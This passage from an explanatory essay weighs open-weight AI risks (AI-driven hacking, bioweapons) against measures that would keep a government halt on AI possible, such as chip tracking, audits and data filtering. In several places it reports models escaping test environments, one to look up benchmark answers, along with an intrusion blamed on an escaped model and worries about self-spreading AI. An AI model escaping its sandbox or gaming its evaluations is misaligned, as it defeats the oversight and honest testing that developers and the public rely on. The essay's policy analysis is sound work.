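A surviving model might also help develop a more dangerous one. Astral Codex Ten considers this less of a worry than people once did, because anyone can use a published model but few have the computing power to improve on it. *The Closing Window* puts more weight on the risk from models that can automate AI research, since they could make rapid progress just by running. The disagreement is partly about how much of that research needs large experiments. If most of it does, closing the data centers would slow it a lot. But if a few copies could find better methods through reasoning and small tests, the surviving models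 would improve even after the halt.

### Attacks with open-weight models in 2026

NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a November blog post, gives one of the most detailed official accounts of how attackers use these models. Since September, the agency has seen attackers combine software that lets AI carry out a hacking operation with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to hosted ones. The most common program was Artex, which people reportedly used to break into the European Commission's systems in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

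The agency found that AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. An AI agent can find within minutes a forgotten access key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. Martin reports that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen, and that for now the attacks are noisy enough to detect easily.

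This partly supports the reassuring argument, since open-weight models had not given attackers abilities that defenders were powerless against. But it did not help the victims that the attack was an old one. Many organizations neglect basic security, and a model that cheaply searches all of them for weaknesses can do a lot of damage with known methods.

A halt would end the illegal resale of hosted models, one of the two sources of AI in the NCSC's account, but attackers could keep using open-weight models, the other source. The agency doesn't say how many attacks involved each, so its account doesn't show how many would continue.

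People who follow open-weight models closely have disagreed about the danger, and some have changed their minds. In June 2026, Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that there was little point in restricting access to Anthropic's Mythos because freely available models were already so close to it. That was premature, judging by Kimi K3's results a month later, though GLM-5.3 had come much closer to Mythos by October.

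The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has defended open-weight models, but reconsidered after a run of serious vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October". Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialize. Lambert also saw some good news in reports that security teams were overworked, because it meant people were responding. The disclosures are weak evidence of harm from open-weight models, since defenders also use AI to find flaws.

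### Biological weapons

Much less is known about biological risk. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay from July 2026, says researchers are still working out how much of it existing models pose. Zhipu published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to TNW's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, so outsiders have little evidence for judging that model's biological risk. Even with good advice from a model, making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

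An earlier case shows how one company's caution can fail to protect anyone. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its hosted Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Around the same time, DeepSeek published an updated R1 with few restrictions, which Özcan and colleagues note outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4. But if R1 had turned out to be at least as dangerous, DeepSeek could not have withdrawn it.

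Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons not to panic about AI-assisted bioterrorism. First, most bioterrorists have been inept, and the median death toll of attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list is zero. Second, AI should make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. The essay predicts that the first small AI-assisted attack will frighten governments into banning open-weight models before a catastrophe.

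In terms of the formula, a small attack would be an early warning, arriving before open-weight models reach the truly dangerous level. A ban then would leave existing copies in circulation, but those copies would be less dangerous. The strongest objection, which the essay itself raises, is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that nobody may attempt a small attack in the short time between the two levels. In the essay's view, AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and hacking will alarm governments first anyway.

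Relying on a warning is risky because it may never come. Özcan and colleagues found no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models when they wrote, but they caution against treating this as evidence of safety. There may have been no attacks because the models aren't capable enough yet, or because the few people who would use them this way haven't tried.

### Which dangers the lag reduces

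The lag is most reassuring when a hosted model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) attributes the Hugging Face intrusion to a model that had escaped its test environment. A halt can stop such a model while it is still on its developer's servers, and the weaker models in private hands may not be capable of the same behavior. This depends on somebody noticing in time, but not on hosted models being aligned enough to protect people, which Astral Codex Ten admits nobody yet knows how to ensure. If an AI could spread by itself, switching off its developer's servers might no longer be enough, and *The Closing Window* describes the release of such a model as almost impossible to reverse.

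Human misuse of open-weight models is different because the person running the copy wants it to keep running. Closing data centers does much more to limit misuse that needs millions of conversations at once than the surviving models' lag behind the frontier does. Against hacking, the lag gives defenders some months to fix the flaws that stronger models find. Those fixes keep protecting people during a halt, except at organizations that never install them.

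A lag of a few months gives much less protection against biological weapons than against software attacks. A software company can ship a fix within days, but the first COVID-19 vaccines took a record time of about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval. Unless defenses are already in place, the lag protects people only if a halt begins before open-weight models can seriously help someone make such a weapon.

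## Measures that would keep a halt possible, and their costs

A halt would be much easier if nobody had yet trained the model that governments feared. Governments and developers can improve the chances of a successful halt by checking models before release and tracking chips. These measures have drawbacks, and defenders of open-weight models doubt that the benefits justify them.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

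In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He calls them pathways and rates how hard each would be to undo.

| Rating | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Owners evade the monitoring of their chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody punishes violations |
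| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new ones; training spreads over many small sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more countries |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Training methods keep improving; a new kind of AI needs far less computing; somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model; somebody releases one; somebody releases a model that can survive without human help |

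The ratings are Barnett's own judgment. A reversible problem can still be serious. If China or the United States refused inspections, an agreement might be impossible until that country accepted them. The pathways also make each other worse. Better training methods, for instance, are more dangerous if many chips are untracked.

Barnett would rather prevent dangerous models from being trained than police inference, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs while running one takes only a few. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to watch every small cluster that could run it. They could not rely on its developer to delete it, since nobody can verify that every copy is gone.

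If nobody trains such a model, people can keep using the existing ones, which Barnett does not consider catastrophically dangerous. His plan would therefore disrupt daily life far less than a full halt. But it depends on acting early, and by December 2026 two models had already solved AISI's hardest hacking test.

### Audits and staged release

UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* names careful selection of training data and audits with full access to the weights as two of the most important safeguards for open-weight models. Full access lets auditors fine-tune a model for harmful tasks, as an attacker would, and measure what it can do afterward, whereas ordinary testers can only send it questions.

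An audit helps only if somebody acts on the result. In July 2026, before Kimi K3's weights were public, British and American government agencies tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models, TechInformed reports. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying, according to Forkast. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once given access to their networks. Moonshot, the Chinese company that developed K3, still published the weights that month, and neither agency had the power to stop it.

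In a staged release, the developer first offers a model as a hosted service and publishes the weights later. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available only through Moonshot's services from October 23, 2026, until November 4, so for 12 days the company could have switched it off. Zhipu (Z.ai) announced a two-week delay for GLM-5.3's weights while it strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By early October, someone had uploaded a version of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed.

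A two-week delay leaves little time to discover a problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. By then anyone could download the model. Longer delays would also make a later halt easier. Each extra month of delay adds about a month to the capability lag, and so to the time governments have to act, unless another developer publishes an equally strong model sooner.

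### Removing dangerous material from training data

A developer can also filter the training data so that a model never learns certain things. In an experiment by UK AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering was more than ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defenses added after training, and it reduced general performance only slightly. However, the experiment removed only biological knowledge, and the filtered models could still use such information if somebody put it in the prompt.

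Hacking ability is harder to filter out because it overlaps with ordinary programming. Moonshot AI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro got better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it that skill. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises in a later stage. It removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the general coding tasks.

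Moonshot then used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, to measure the effect. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

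The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. This may be partly because K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned. An attacker could also fine-tune the model on the missing material, or use DeepSeek's model, which is also open-weight and scored higher.

Moonshot says it doesn't want open-weight models to push the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. That standard would provide little reassurance in a halt, because the closed models would no longer be available.

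### Models that resist tampering or need special chips

Researchers have tried to train models whose safeguards survive fine-tuning. According to UK AISI, an attacker can still undo this protection in minutes with a few dozen training examples. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Progress is hard to judge because research teams test their defenses against different attacks. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common test and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models.

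Another idea is to encrypt a model's weights so that only approved chips can run it. Gomes describes chips that check an operating license, even offline, and slow down or stop when it expires. Open-weight models have no central off switch, but a government could halt a model protected this way by refusing to renew the licenses.

Running large models only on protected hardware is still a long way off. Most protected hardware available now is in ordinary processors, and Gomes cites tests in which GPUs were on average 12 times as fast. Older chips without the feature would remain in use for years. If anyone extracted the weights even once, they would be an ordinary file that runs anywhere, like the models people have already downloaded.

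### Tracking chips and MIRI's 16-chip limit

*The Closing Window* recommends that governments find existing stocks of AI chips and require new ones to prove their location in order to work. It also suggests limiting small buyers' chip purchases and offering them cloud access instead. A university could still use the same chips, but they would sit in a large data center that inspectors can find.

MIRI's governance team has drafted a treaty along these lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100 chips (1,280 GB) would have to be in a monitored facility.

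Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a limit set at that number would affect very few individuals. The chips would need about a week to reach the level that requires approval and two years to reach the banned level. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce, because small clusters are hard to find.

The table shows when Scher and colleagues expect authorities to have found clusters of each size. The last column assumes 20 H100s per copy of Kimi K3.

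| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Found by | Time to reach the banned training level | Copies of Kimi K3 it could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | 500 |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | 50 |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | 5 |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | One, if compressed further |
| 1 | Never | 32 years | None |

The limit works much better against training than against inference. Compressed to about three bits per weight, Kimi K3 would take up roughly 1,050 GB and fit on 16 H100s, and DeepSeek V4 Pro fits without further compression. Scher and colleagues write that preventing people from using published models is not feasible. They would ban only large modifications, which they define as further training that uses more than 10²³ operations.

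### Why chips already sold are a problem

New AI chips come from a few factories, so governments could register each one as it is made. Chips already sold are harder to register because they may have changed hands several times, and smugglers have kept some out of the records. Current chips also lack tracking software. Manufacturers could add it in an update, but Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline to install it. They suggest bundling it with security fixes and paying owners to hand over their chips or move them to monitored sites.

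Large sites are hard to hide because they use so much power. A hidden site with 10,000 chips running on diesel would need about one tank truck of fuel a day, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a halt. Sixteen H100s need only about 22 kilowatts, including cooling.

The timetable may be optimistic even for medium-sized clusters. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 1,000 chips to be found within ten days, but elsewhere they say it is unclear how hard finding them would be. Their draft treaty gives countries 120 days to gather all clusters above the limit, although their timetable allows two years for the smallest.

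Gomes is less worried about old chips because their share of the total will shrink as controlled chips replace them. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. They are right at least about inference, since one percent of the chips sold by the end of 2025 would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to hold 10,000 copies of Kimi K3. Gomes's argument gets stronger over time because chips eventually fail.

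### What the restrictions would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI, exposing secrets to inspectors, hurting industry and creating powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They would also restrict research into better training methods, which they call "normally a bad idea". Without that restriction, their 16-chip limit would soon be too high. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, the equivalent limit after three years would be about half of one H100 chip, and governments would have to monitor home computers.

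The treaty would hurt open research early, because it would ban the open Marin project's planned training run of about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Safety research also needs open weights, since outsiders can't test how a model responds to tampering unless they can modify it. UK AISI, which studies the dangers of open-weight models, also says they make AI more transparent and the market less concentrated.

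The economic benefits of open-weight AI are plausible but poorly measured. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but they found little evidence on open-weight AI itself. Competition seems to keep prices down, since open models cost businesses far less per token than closed ones.

Cloud access is also a poor substitute for people who need privacy, such as a hospital that can keep patient records in the building by running its own model. A rule that made small buyers rent their computing would subject them to the provider's policies, such as the safeguards that hindered Hugging Face's security team.

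Countries without their own frontier developers have even more reason to object. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that downloaded models are one of the few ways such countries can use advanced AI without depending on foreign companies. The US order that took Fable 5 away from foreigners supports this argument.

Gomes also warns that restrictions without good alternatives push people toward smuggled chips, offshore providers and unapproved tools. In a survey Gomes cites, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organization had banned. The survey shows that people break such rules, but it doesn't show that the rules made anyone less safe. Like the sanctions on Tornado Cash, a restriction on open-weight models could mostly drive away lawful users, and the remaining use would be harder to see.

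### What evidence each side would accept

Özcan and colleagues would allow a developer to publish an advanced model once it had credible evidence that the risks were under control. A full-access audit could provide that evidence if skilled testers tried to fine-tune the model for harm and failed. A defense against tampering that survived years of independent attacks would strengthen the case for publishing more capable models.

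Defenders of open weights want evidence that a restriction would reduce harm rather than move it elsewhere. They might accept limits on a model that gave attackers a serious ability they could not get from existing models, especially if researchers and poorer countries received affordable access to something comparable. Gomes would accept controls built into chips if several countries shared authority over them.

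Both sides can find support in the government test of Kimi K3. It showed that the model, which anyone would soon be able to download, could break into a weakly defended network but was far behind the best closed models. Better records of real attacks would help more than another benchmark. If investigators reported which model each attacker used and whether a simpler tool would have worked, people could see how much harm open-weight models add.

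*The Closing Window* recommends acting before the danger is clear, because evidence of it may arrive too late. Defenders of open weights can fairly answer that the same reasoning would justify restricting almost any model. The two sides disagree least about measures that do not affect existing models, such as registering new chips and auditing the strongest models before release.
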